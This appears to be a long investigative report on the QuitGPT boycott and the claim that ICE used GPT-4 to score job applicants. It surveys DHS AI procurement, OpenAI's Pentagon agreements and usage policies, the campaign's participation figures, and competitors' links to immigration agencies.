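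OpenAI also has less control over indirect customers. If an agency buys ChatGPT from OpenAI and breaks the rules, OpenAI can suspend the account or end the contract. If a contractor uses GPT-4 through Azure, the contractor or agency has agreed to Microsoft's terms, and OpenAI depends on Microsoft to set and enforce limits. Some intermediaries pass OpenAI's rules on directly. For instance, Databricks, a data software company, hosts a copy of OpenAI's usage policies on its documentation site.

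The contractor could also have bought access to the model directly from OpenAI instead of through Azure. OpenAI's customer would then have been the contractor rather than ICE, and OpenAI could have questioned the contractor or cut off its access.

OpenAI formed a partnership with Leidos, a large government contractor, to "transform federal operations", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Partners with Major Government Contractor to ‘Transform Federal Operations’*. Leidos works for DHS, and the inventory lists it as a vendor of body-scanning software for the Transportation Security Administration. Gizmodo asked about Leidos' work for DHS but had received no reply by publication. The partnership gives OpenAI's models another possible route into the department, but there is no evidence that ICE has used this route.

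### The 2024 trials

DHS's public association with OpenAI began under President Biden in March 2024, when the department announced three trials of generative AI with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as partners. Del Valle's *Homeland Security is testing AI to help with immigration* refers to "three $5 million AI pilot programs", which could mean $5 million in total or $5 million for each.

HSI, ICE's criminal investigation branch, planned to use language models to search large stores of data and summarise investigative reports. DHS said this could help investigators detect fentanyl networks and identify the victims and perpetrators of child exploitation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) planned to use AI to help local governments prepare for disasters. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which screens asylum seekers, planned to train its officers with chatbots that would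 play applicants in mock interviews.

Neither Del Valle nor FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* matches each agency to a single company, and one trial could have used models from two or three. FEDagent adds that DHS was using cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so a named partner's model may have reached the department through one of them. The published accounts don't establish that HSI used OpenAI's model. If it did, part of ICE had worked with the company's technology on criminal investigations nearly two years before the résumé tool.

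At the end of October 2024 DHS announced that it had "successfully tested" all three, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024). The department, which was assessing its own project, also said it had learned about the tools' limitations and practical effects. MeriTalk (2024) described the milestone as the end of a first phase, so some of the work may have continued. In a January 2025 playbook drawing on its experience with generative AI, DHS noted that some AI systems were expensive to use through existing cloud contracts, FedScoop reported.

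### ChatGPT Gov and the first Pentagon award

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. For sensitive government work, it now offers its models through ChatGPT Gov and Amazon's government cloud. Versions of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's models have also passed FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services. These products make it easier for ICE to buy from OpenAI, but they don't show that it has.

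In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a one-year award worth up to $200 million. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* describes it as the company's first formal Pentagon contract. OpenAI was to develop prototypes for military healthcare, programme data analysis and cyber defence. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s Defense Department deal targets healthcare, data analysis, and cyber defense* reports that all uses had to follow OpenAI's usage policies.

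The $200 million was a ceiling, though many reports treated it as money that OpenAI would receive. Poulson found that by the spring of 2026 the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of it, or 1 per cent.

When OpenAI announced the award, it listed its earlier government customers as the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury, according to Gizmodo. It did not list DHS, which had named OpenAI as a partner the year before. The omission would make sense if DHS had accessed OpenAI's model through a cloud company, or if the partnership had never involved a contract.

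### Whether DHS took up the $1 offer

GSA's $1 deal for ChatGPT Enterprise, announced in August 2025, gave each agency a year's access and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. Agencies could order through a reseller at the special price until 30 September 2026, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*.

FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) includes a GSA official's statement that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under GSA's discount programme by May 2026, giving about 3.4 million people access. Those figures include similar deals with Google and Anthropic and don't identify the agencies. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had more than 1 million government users, including those in state and local governments.

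There is clearer evidence that other departments adopted ChatGPT. The Treasury Department wrote its *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), dated 2 February, because federal law requires such a review for systems that handle personal information. A similar assessment by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) states that ChatGPT would be available in all the department's divisions. TechRadar reported that HHS urged staff to use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini after the government broke with Anthropic.

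No such order, announcement or privacy assessment is publicly known for DHS or ICE. DHS also had less reason to accept the offer, since it had withdrawn permission to use commercial chatbots three months earlier. However, a $1 order might be too small to appear in a spending database, so the lack of a record doesn't rule out a trial. DHS probably did not adopt ChatGPT across the department, because it would have had to reverse its policy and tell tens of thousands of employees.

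OpenAI would have earned only about $120 from the offer even if all of the roughly 120 orders had been for ChatGPT at $1 each. The more likely benefit to OpenAI was future business. In a paper cited by FedScoop, Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, argued that the true costs come later, once agencies depend on a product and have less power to negotiate.

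Under the successor deal, OpenAI's income depends on how much its tools are used. The deal runs for 27 months with no minimum order, according to GSA. ICE is eligible, like any other federal agency, but there is no record that it has bought anything under the deal. If ICE orders through a reseller or a cloud marketplace, the purchase might not appear in a search for OpenAI among ICE's contractors.

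### DHSChat and STELLA

DHS launched its own chatbot, DHSChat, in December 2024 for about 19,000 headquarters employees and selected users at ten of its agencies. Michael Boyce, who ran the department's AI Corps, said that it used the same underlying capabilities as commercial tools such as ChatGPT but that DHS had developed it internally, according to Government Executive (2024). DHS probably built the application around an existing large language model, since few agencies train their own from scratch. The launch coverage doesn't name the model, and Boyce's comparison to ChatGPT doesn't establish that it came from OpenAI.

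Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff* (2024) reported that the department planned to keep Social Security numbers, medical records and personal information about refugees and asylum seekers out of the chatbot. In the same interview, Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Homeland Security secretary, said some technology companies might refuse to take part in immigration work if the new administration brought back policies such as separating families. By June 2025, everyone in the Coast Guard could use DHSChat, Murray wrote.

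ICE's own platform, STELLA, also has no documented link to OpenAI, since ICE told Wilkinson only that it was still choosing the models.

### The agreement on classified networks

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI published excerpts of the agreement but not the price. The excerpts allow the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions. The models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety controls, and OpenAI employees with security clearances help oversee them.

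OpenAI's promise to prevent mass domestic surveillance drew immediate doubts. Fortune (2026) noted that experts have long warned that AI can combine scattered data, such as a person's location, finances and search history, into a detailed picture of their life. Much of that data is for sale, so a government might be able to build one without a warrant.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the change but not formally signed it.

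ICE is not a party to the agreement, so it doesn't give the agency access to OpenAI's models. But one clause could matter for immigration enforcement. It bars domestic law enforcement uses "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The 1878 Act generally stops the military from enforcing civilian law unless Congress has authorised it. If the law allows the military to help ICE with a task, the clause doesn't stop the military from using OpenAI's system to do so.

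The added protection also leaves out many of the people ICE is trying to deport. In US surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and lawful permanent residents, which would exclude most people in the country without legal status. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" narrow the protection further, because it may not cover information about Americans that analysts collect while looking for someone else.

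OpenAI argues that its protections go beyond this wording because it controls the safety software and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. It says the contract also ties the Pentagon to current surveillance and weapons rules, even if the government later loosens them. Outsiders can't check these claims against the full text. The Intercept (2026) reports that neither side has released it, and that OpenAI answered questions about specific contract language only with links to its chief executive's public statements.

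### OpenAI's rules in January and now

OpenAI's usage policies apply far more broadly than the Pentagon agreement, and they cover hiring. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect on 29 October 2025 and were in force when ICE started using the résumé tool. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, months after ICE retired the tool.

| Use | In January 2026 | Since 20 November 2026 |
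|---|---|---|
| National security and intelligence | OpenAI must approve | OpenAI must approve |
| Law enforcement | No approval required; human review of high-stakes decisions | OpenAI must approve; human review of high-stakes actions |
| Employment | Human review of high-stakes decisions | Human review of high-stakes actions, including "other steps" that materially affect a person |
| Surveillance | No monitoring or profiling that compromises people's privacy without their authorisation | The same, plus an explicit ban on mass domestic surveillance by approved government users |
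| Predicting crime | No predictions based solely on personal traits or profiling | The same |

The January rules prohibited automating high-stakes employment decisions "without human review", but did not ban software that scored job applicants. ICE would have complied if recruiters considered each application and used the score as one piece of information, but not if the software rejected everyone below a cut-off and nobody looked at those applications. ICE hasn't disclosed which it did.

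Between those cases, the rule is vague because the January policy did not define how thorough a review had to be. A recruiter who spent five seconds on each low-scoring résumé before rejecting it would have reviewed it in some sense, but Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can follow an AI's recommendations closely even when they have several minutes.

Another clause barred evaluating people on the basis of their "personal traits". Read literally, it might cover a tool that scored applicants for enthusiasm or integrity. OpenAI more likely meant social scoring and profiling, because those are its examples and the rule on human review would make little sense if scoring applicants were already forbidden. A tool that scored education and police experience would almost certainly have been allowed.

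ICE probably didn't need OpenAI's approval in January either. At the time, the policy required approval only for national security and intelligence uses, and screening résumés is ordinary personnel work, even at an agency with some national security duties. It is less clear whether ICE would need approval under the current rules, because choosing who becomes a deportation officer could count as a law enforcement purpose or just as easily as employment, where OpenAI requires human review but not approval.

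The new wording would make an automatic cut-off harder to defend. Before November, ICE could have argued that a score only narrowed the pool of applicants and that the hiring decision came later. The rule now covers any step that materially affects a person's employment, which would include rejecting an application before anyone has read it.

OpenAI also began requiring intermediaries to get approval if they give others direct access to its models. A contractor doesn't need that approval just for building a model into its own application, as AIS appears to have done. If ICE had commissioned the same tool in December 2026, this rule would not have required the contractor to tell OpenAI about it.

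For enforcement work, the current policy refers to a separate document, *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*. In it, OpenAI rules out automated findings that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or detention, and requires human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". The document's definition of mass domestic surveillance covers surveillance of a country's own population and "other people within its jurisdiction". This includes immigrants without legal status, whom the wording added to the Pentagon agreement does not cover.

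The principles still allow much of what ICE does. They permit investigations and prohibit surveillance only when it is "unauthorized or unconstrained". ELITE, the Palantir tool that extracts addresses from warrants for officers to review, would probably comply if it used an OpenAI model, because officers decide which leads to pursue. A system that ranked people for arrest would be a harder case, particularly if officers rarely departed from its ranking.

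OpenAI intends its decisions on government requests to form a kind of case law. It has promised to share those precedents within the company but has not promised to publish them, so the public may not learn whether it has approved or refused a request from ICE.

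## How the campaign used the claim

QuitGPT's organisers mentioned ICE's résumé tool in a single sentence on a long web page, as part of their answer to why they were targeting ChatGPT if all AI companies are bad. They first cited the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to MAGA Inc. and the $1 million that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave to Trump's inaugural fund. They then cited the résumé tool, followed by $50 million in spending against state regulation of AI. Further down the page, they listed six complaints under separate headings, none of which concerned ICE.

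ICE was more prominent in the rest of the pitch. The organisers wanted to "send a clear signal to ICE enablers", and they wrote that OpenAI's leaders were cosying up to Trump "while ICE is killing Americans". The donations connected OpenAI to ICE only through Trump. The résumé tool was the only fact on the page that connected them directly, so the sentence about it was more important to the campaign's case than its length suggests.

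### What would end the boycott

The organisers promised to end the campaign once OpenAI's executives committed to "STOP all donations to Trump, Republicans, and their Big Tech SuperPAC". They did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 from ICE, so the executives could have met the demand while ICE continued to score applicants with the model. When ICE retired the tool, that did not meet the campaign's demand.

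On 3 February this demand appeared under the heading "Stop Buying Elections". By 17 February QuitGPT had changed the heading to "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism" without changing the demand. The new heading fits the demand poorly because Congress funds ICE. At best, donations to a pro-Trump super PAC fund ICE indirectly, by helping elect politicians who vote for its budget, and Brockman's donation came too late to affect the largest increase in that budget. Townhall's *Democrats Boycotting OpenAI Over Support for Trump* dates the donation to September 2025, two months after Trump signed the law that gave ICE about $75 billion.

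The organisers added to their demands after OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. In *Raving Against the Machine*, they said OpenAI must also refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They described their core goal as getting the company to "stop enabling authoritarianism". That could cover work for ICE, but their specific demands still did not include the agency.

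### The Brockman donations

The campaign's slogan that OpenAI's executives were "Trump's biggest donors" needs a qualification, which the organisers gave further down. The Brockmans were the largest donors in MAGA Inc.'s latest filing, by $5 million, but Crypto.com gave more over the whole of 2025, at $30 million.

The organisers also wrote that "they" had given Trump 26 times more than any other major AI company. That figure probably comes from adding Altman's $1 million to the Brockmans' $25 million and comparing the total with a rival's $1 million. It treats gifts from executives as gifts from their employer. OpenAI objected to that treatment in June 2026 in the case of a different super PAC, Leading the Future, which campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. It said Brockman was involved "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company", as quoted in *OpenAI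 President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

Brockman had made it harder to separate his donations from OpenAI. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who backed the boycott in an essay for The Guardian, recalls that Brockman told Wired his donations served OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity (Bregman (2026), in *Quit ChatGPT*). If a company's president gives money to advance its mission, customers can reasonably hold the company partly responsible.

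Brockman has since come close to meeting part of the campaign's demand. He and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million. They paid half, and on 30 September The New York Times reported that they would not pay the rest. Brockman had told staff in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". This falls short of the commitment QuitGPT wanted, and it doesn't cover donations to Trump or other Republicans.

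The change is also hard to attribute to the boycott. Yildirim describes a wider backlash, in which more than 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged their party to refuse the super PAC's money and OpenAI employees gave over $200,000 to a group formed to oppose the PAC. QuitGPT may have contributed, but Brockman also faced opposition from within his own company.

### From a résumé tool to a boycott

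The campaign never spelled out its argument about ICE in full. Its website and its supporters' essays imply four premises:

1. ICE uses an OpenAI model.
2. OpenAI helps ICE by supplying it.
3. People who cancel ChatGPT subscriptions hurt OpenAI.
4. The damage to OpenAI makes other companies, and eventually the administration, behave differently.

DHS's inventory supports the claim that ICE used an OpenAI model, but only in the past tense since the agency retired the tool.

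How much OpenAI helped is less clear. The tool came too late for most of the hiring drive, and another company's model could have done the same job. OpenAI probably earned at most a few thousand dollars from it.

Many supporters of the boycott would reject that way of measuring it. Someone can object to a company doing any business with ICE, however small, even if ICE could easily hire another company. This objection depends less on how much OpenAI helped than on whether it chose to help. If a contractor reached GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud, as seems likely, OpenAI may have learned about the tool from the news, though it could still have objected afterwards.

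### What a cancellation costs OpenAI

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor and podcaster, gave the most detailed account of how cancellations could do damage. His *Resist and Unsubscribe* (Galloway, 2026) called on 30 January for a month-long "economic strike" against technology companies, starting on 1 February. He argued that a 2 per cent loss of revenue at L'Oréal would not affect national politics but the same loss at OpenAI would, because investors had valued AI companies on the assumption that they would keep growing fast.

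Crooks and Liars (2026) quotes Galloway's arithmetic. A ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. OpenAI was about to raise money at a valuation of about $850 billion, or $42.50 for each dollar of its $20 billion in yearly revenue. Multiplying $240 by 42.5 gives $10,200, which he rounds to a $10,000 loss in OpenAI's value for each cancellation.

The multiplication is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Investors agree on OpenAI's value when they put in money, so there is no share price that moves when a customer leaves, and they wouldn't notice one cancellation. The figure of 42.5 is high because they expect revenue to grow. A wave of cancellations could therefore cost OpenAI more than Galloway's formula predicts if it lowered those expectations, and almost nothing if it didn't.

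Galloway's own threshold for what would matter is a better test. Two per cent of $20 billion is $400 million, or about 1.7 million subscriptions at $240 a year. QuitGPT's organisers estimate that they directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, a figure that Psst.org did not verify. Those would cost OpenAI about $48 million a year, roughly an eighth of the threshold. Galloway put paying users at 5 per cent of more than 800 million, so 200,000 is at most one subscriber in 200.

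OpenAI's revenue grew during the first weeks of the boycott, from an annualised $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $25 billion by the end of February, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. It might have grown faster without the campaign, and the February figure predates nearly all of the reaction to the Pentagon agreement. After that agreement, Alberto wrote in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that ChatGPT was losing subscribers and market share while Anthropic's Claude was gaining them.

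The campaign exaggerated OpenAI's financial weakness. It claimed on its website that the company was "losing 3x more than they earn". Bregman put the expected loss for 2026 at $14 billion, which is less than OpenAI's revenue by either of the figures above. In another version, quoted by Black Enterprise, he wrote that the company spent three dollars for every dollar it earned, which would make the loss twice its revenue, not three times. But OpenAI was losing money and needed investors. By June it had also reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so a visible fall in subscribers could have been awkward even if the lost fees were small.

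Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Bregman asked them to delete the app too, because their conversations "still feed the machine". But serving free users takes computing power, and OpenAI had only begun to earn advertising money from them, so it isn't obvious that losing a free user harms the company.

### From OpenAI to other companies and the White House

Bregman and Galloway had different ideas about how pressure on one company would affect anyone else. Bregman wanted to make an example of OpenAI. He argued that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, and contrasted QuitGPT with #DeleteFacebook, which asked people to give up their photos, friends and community groups. He wrote that cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds and that the alternatives are as good or better. TechRadar was less sure that quitting was easy, since people who rely on a chatbot for work give up more than people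 who switch soft drinks.

Bregman's main precedent is the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, in which Black residents of the Alabama city refused for 381 days to ride its segregated buses. The comparison supports the idea of choosing one target. But the riders withheld fares from the company that ran the segregated buses, to change how it seated passengers. The courts also helped them by ruling the segregation unconstitutional. ChatGPT subscribers were withholding money from a company whose model ICE used for one personnel task, and their demand was about political donations.

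That mismatch weakens the signal to other companies. If the boycott had persuaded OpenAI's executives to stop giving money to Republicans, the head of another AI company would have learned to avoid large donations to Trump. But a company that sold software to ICE and gave nothing to politicians would have had little reason to stop selling it.

Galloway wanted to put pressure on Trump through the stock market. He wrote that Trump is unmoved by protest but cares about markets, and that seven technology companies made up more than a third of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He argued that if enough people cut their spending, the losses could spread from OpenAI to Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, which would put pressure on the White House. He cited two occasions when Trump had backed down after markets fell, first over tariffs in April 2025 and then over threats against European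 countries that opposed his demand for Greenland.

In both of those cases, however, investors were reacting to something Trump had done, and he could calm them by undoing it. A fall in technology shares after a boycott would have many possible causes, and Trump could blame any of them. The fall would also have to be large. Galloway's campaign claimed to have reduced technology companies' value by about $246 million in less than a month, according to Crooks and Liars. The campaign seems to have calculated this figure from reported cancellations, and it equals about 0.03 per cent of OpenAI's valuation alone.

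The two plans also conflict. Galloway needed people to spend less on AI overall, and at first he asked them to cancel Claude as well as ChatGPT. QuitGPT encouraged them to switch to another chatbot. Moving a $20 subscription takes money from OpenAI but leaves the AI industry's total income unchanged, so it gives investors no reason to sell stocks across the market.

Galloway's argument never depended on the résumé tool. Fortune (2026) reported that he chose ten companies, among them Netflix and Uber, for their "outsized influence" over the economy and Trump. In his original essay, his examples of companies with ICE contracts were AT&T, Dell and FedEx. QuitGPT's organisers say he later refocused his whole campaign on ChatGPT, partly because of their campaign.

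### How the wording changed

In a sentence published in February, QuitGPT named a tool, its purpose and the model behind it. Other people who repeated the claim usually left out at least one of these details.

In March a supporter posted a campaign text called *QuitGPT* on a discussion forum, under a headline about "Trump's killer robot deal". The text contains the sentence "ICE uses OpenAI technology for recruitment", which was still true but vaguer. A reader could take it to mean that ICE had bought ChatGPT for its recruiters or relied on OpenAI for the entire hiring drive.

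Bregman chose his tense carefully but was careless about the product when he wrote that ICE employees "have used a screening tool powered by ChatGPT". He also wrote that OpenAI was helping the government decide "who to hire for deportation raids", and Black Enterprise used a similar phrase. DHS's entry, as FedScoop reported it, covers candidates for jobs at ICE without saying which jobs. Deportation officers are a reasonable guess, given whom the agency was hiring, but ICE also employs lawyers and programmers. It is also not known how much the scores influenced hiring decisions.

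Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT*, a page on a British list of boycotts, keeps the details about GPT-4 and CV screening but describes ICE's use of the tool in the present tense, which was accurate until the middle of 2026. The page also attributes half of Leading the Future's $100 million to Brockman, who promised that amount but paid $25 million.

Galloway's campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, called ChatGPT "Trump's biggest tech donor and a facilitator of ICE" on its website. The word "facilitator" is broad enough to be defensible, since a company whose model sorts an agency's job applicants does make some of the agency's work easier. But the campaign put OpenAI on a list of companies with influence over the economy and the president. It had a separate list of "active enablers of ICE", with evidence for each company, such as a $90 million award to AT&T, $18 million to Dell's government business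 and a $2.3 million delivery contract with FedEx. MediaPost blurred this distinction when it described the campaign as targeting the technology companies "working most closely with ICE".

The actor Mark Ruffalo went further than any of them, telling his followers on social media that "their tech powers ICE", according to Townhall. His phrase overstates the role of one personnel tool, still being tested when DHS disclosed it, in an agency that arrests and deports people. It would be fair if OpenAI's models ran inside Palantir's systems for finding people to arrest, but ICE has not said whose models those systems use. Ruffalo was most likely shortening the campaign's phrase "powered by", which had described the tool.

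Bregman also made the largest claim about what a boycott could do, saying in a LinkedIn video that cancelling ChatGPT was "one of the most impactful things you can do to fight ICE". But OpenAI could not have stopped ICE's raids even by withdrawing GPT-4, and cancelling could affect the agency only through the chain of investors, executives and politicians that Galloway described.

### What OpenAI and its staff said

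Altman criticised ICE privately in late January, before the boycott had drawn much attention. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti, he told employees in an internal message that "what's happening with ICE is going too far" and that patriotism included a duty to push back against overreach. He distinguished deporting violent criminals from what the agency was doing at the time. In the same message, he called Trump "a very strong leader" and said he hoped Trump would unite the country, according to *Sam Altman reportedly says ICE ‘is going too far’ while praising Trump* (Munis, 2026).

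Altman also told staff that he had spoken to administration officials that Monday, and that OpenAI would not make "a lot of performative statements" about politics. Hundreds of employees reacted warmly. His message shows that he had reservations about the agency, but he can't have been responding to the complaint about GPT-4, since he apparently sent the message before DHS published its inventory. He also did not discuss OpenAI's business with the government in the parts that became public.

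More than 450 workers from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and other companies signed a letter urging their chief executives to call the White House, demand that ICE leave American cities and cancel any contracts with the agency. OpenAI had no known contract with ICE, though its executives could have asked Microsoft and other intermediaries how the agency was using OpenAI's models. Galloway wrote that James Dyett, a senior OpenAI executive, had complained publicly that technology leaders were angrier about a proposed wealth tax in California than about "masked ICE agents terrorizing communities".

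TechRadar reported in February that OpenAI had not publicly responded to the campaign, and the company did not answer Platformer's request for comment in March. OpenAI has made no known public statement about the résumé tool, including on whether ICE used GPT-4 or whether the company approved.

OpenAI said much more about its agreement with the Pentagon, which it defended publicly and revised within days. According to QuitGPT's organisers, Altman admitted at a staff meeting that he had handled the deal badly. Platformer reported that he also defended working with the government on principle, arguing at a conference in March that companies harm society if they give up on democracy because they dislike whoever is in power.

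OpenAI probably felt it had to defend the terms of the Pentagon agreement because it had negotiated and announced the deal itself. It probably had less reason to discuss the résumé tool, which was small and had probably come through someone else, and any comment would have drawn attention to it.

### How many people took part

In February TechRadar reported that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on QuitGPT's website to say they had cancelled ChatGPT or would. That same month Futurism wrote of 700,000 "supporters". The figures differ because they measure different things. According to a footnote on the website by 17 February, the large counter covered people who had "Shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org", so it could include people who shared a post but kept paying OpenAI.

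Two weeks earlier the organisers had said that the people in the counter had "joined the boycott". They changed this to the more accurate "taken action". Later reports used this broader meaning. On 2 March, Farrant's *Cancel ChatGPT* (2026) gave a total of more than 1.5 million, which included people who had only shared messages. Soon afterwards, FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported 2.5 million on a similar basis. By June the organisers were also using what they called "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. If this data measures declines in ChatGPT use, the total could include people who left for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

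| When | Campaign's figure | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | More than 17,000 | Signed pledges to cancel, or reports of having done so | TechRadar |
| February 2026 | 700,000 | Social media shares and sign-ups | Futurism |
| 2 March 2026 | More than 1.5 million | Cancellations, shares and sign-ups | Farrant |
| Early March 2026 | More than 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and shares | FOX 13 News |
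| Spring 2026 | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media and the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |
| Spring 2026 | More than 200,000 | Cancellations the organisers believe they caused | *Raving Against the Machine* |
| June 2026 | 4 million | Signatures, share counts and app usage data | Tom's Guide |

All of these numbers come from the campaign, and no outside audit is known. The organisers' June total is lower than the one they gave in the spring, so they may have rounded up in the interview or changed their method. In its introduction to that interview, Psst.org says the campaign got over four million people to cancel subscriptions, about 20 times the organisers' own estimate.

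The pledge count is the best early measure of how many people meant to leave ChatGPT, though it includes both people who had cancelled and people who only intended to. The later estimate of 200,000 cancellations is plausible for a service with tens of millions of subscribers, but the organisers did not explain how they separated cancellations caused by their campaign from those caused by the news about the Pentagon.

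### What made people quit

No known survey asked people why they cancelled, so the only evidence is interviews and timing. Both suggest that the résumé tool led some people to cancel but was not the main reason for most.

Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer, told MIT Technology Review that Brockman's donation was "the straw that broke the camel's back". When he cancelled his $20 subscription, a form asked what OpenAI could do to keep him, and he wrote "Don't support the fascist regime", according to Futurism. His answer did not mention ICE's use of GPT-4 to score résumés.

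TechRadar wrote that the tool was the last straw for others, but did not name any of them. Such people may well have existed. The report appeared within weeks of the killings in Minneapolis, when a connection to ICE that would otherwise have seemed dull could easily have persuaded someone who already disliked OpenAI to join the boycott.

The campaign's numbers rose fastest after attention had moved from ICE to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI announced at the end of February. The campaign's counter went from 700,000 in February to 2.5 million in early March. The organisers say that people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost 600 per cent above the previous rate right after the deal. Some of the growth probably came earlier, from celebrities and from Bregman's posts. But the claim about ICE had been on the website since at least 3 February, and nothing new had come out about the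 tool, so the claim can't easily explain a sudden jump four weeks later.

On 3 March about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They told Platformer they had come because of concerns about killer robots, mass surveillance, billionaires, data centres, Anthropic's treatment by the Pentagon and human extinction. Perrin Milliken, who works for a climate nonprofit, had switched from ChatGPT to Gemini because of that week's events. None of the protesters Platformer quotes mentioned ICE or the résumé tool. They were a small group at a protest prompted by the Pentagon deal, so their reasons may differ from those of people who had cancelled in early February. But many said they had recently left ChatGPT, and they are among the few quitters whose reasons are on record.

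### After the tool's retirement

QuitGPT is not known to have acknowledged that ICE retired the tool. The organisers could have claimed the retirement as a success, even without proof that they had caused it, but by July they were discussing other issues. A statement they issued in June was about OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market.

On 10 August, about a month after DHS's update, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. QuitGPT organised the protest with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. The activists stayed for two hours, and police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Their banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and some held signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one organiser, Raya Gupta, who spoke of jobs, clean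 drinking water and the power of big technology companies over elections, but not of ICE. In October other activists rallied outside the San Francisco headquarters to demand regulation by Congress and a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

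## Whether the same records point to OpenAI's competitors

QuitGPT suggested other chatbots for people to use instead of ChatGPT. In mid-February 2026, its website first listed three smaller services, Confer, Alpine and Lumo, as "higher privacy and open-source alternatives", followed by two corporate options, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. It strongly advised against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company.

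People who left ChatGPT because of ICE could make largely the same complaint about Google as a replacement, at least at the level of DHS. Anthropic's links to the department are more limited, and none is known to lead to ICE. Microsoft, which the campaign did not recommend, has better-documented ties to ICE than OpenAI does.

### Google and Adobe

On 28 January, the day DHS published the entry about GPT-4, it also released a list of the commercial AI products it uses for common tasks. Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review report, identified two video generators on the list, Google's Veo 3 and Adobe's Firefly. DHS listed both under editing images, videos and other public affairs material, and estimated that it had between 100 and 1,000 licences for the tools. It used Veo 3 through Flow, a Google program for assembling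 generated clips into whole videos with dialogue and background noise.

This is the same kind of evidence as the GPT-4 entry, since the department named the product in both cases. But the coverage attributes the video tools to DHS as a whole, whereas the résumé tool was ICE's own. ICE and other immigration agencies had been posting videos that celebrated mass deportations, showed the faces of people they had arrested and advertised for recruits. Some of the videos looked AI-generated, but outsiders can't tell whether a particular one was, or which program made it. Nobody has shown that ICE used Veo for its recruitment advertising, but if it did, Google helped attract the applicants whom OpenAI's model was later meant to score.

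Google, Adobe and DHS did not immediately answer questions about the list. More than 140 current and former Google employees and more than 30 from Adobe were among the technology workers pressing their employers to take a stand against ICE, but Google's leaders had not responded publicly. The previous October, Google and Apple had removed ICE-tracking apps from their stores, citing safety risks.

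Google is also involved in border surveillance. The Intercept (2025) obtained federal contract documents on a CBP plan to modernise older video towers in Arizona so that software could detect approaching people and vehicles without someone constantly watching the screens. IBM and a smaller company, Equitus, were to supply the image recognition, and Google's cloud was to connect their services. The plan covered 50 towers with up to 100 cameras, according to the Latin Times.

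The Intercept contrasted the plan with a 2020 assurance to staff from Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, that Google was doing no immigration enforcement work on the border with Mexico. The documents show that this was no longer true by 2025, but they date from years after Kurian's statement and don't prove it was false when he made it. The project belongs to CBP, not ICE, and Gemini has no known role in it. Gemini's absence gives a boycotter little reason to treat Google differently, because ChatGPT had no role in ICE's résumé tool either, and the objection in both cases is to the company rather than its chatbot.

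### Microsoft

Microsoft's connection to ICE is the best documented of the four. The evidence includes the Azure purchases and the Azure-based translation tool in DHS's updated inventory. The Guardian and two partner publications also obtained leaked documents showing that ICE relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud. Particle.news' *Microsoft Confirms ICE Uses Its Cloud Tools* reports from those documents that ICE stored about 400 terabytes on Microsoft's systems in July 2025 and roughly 1,400 by January 2026. The agency also appeared to be using Microsoft's AI tools to search and analyse images, audio and video.

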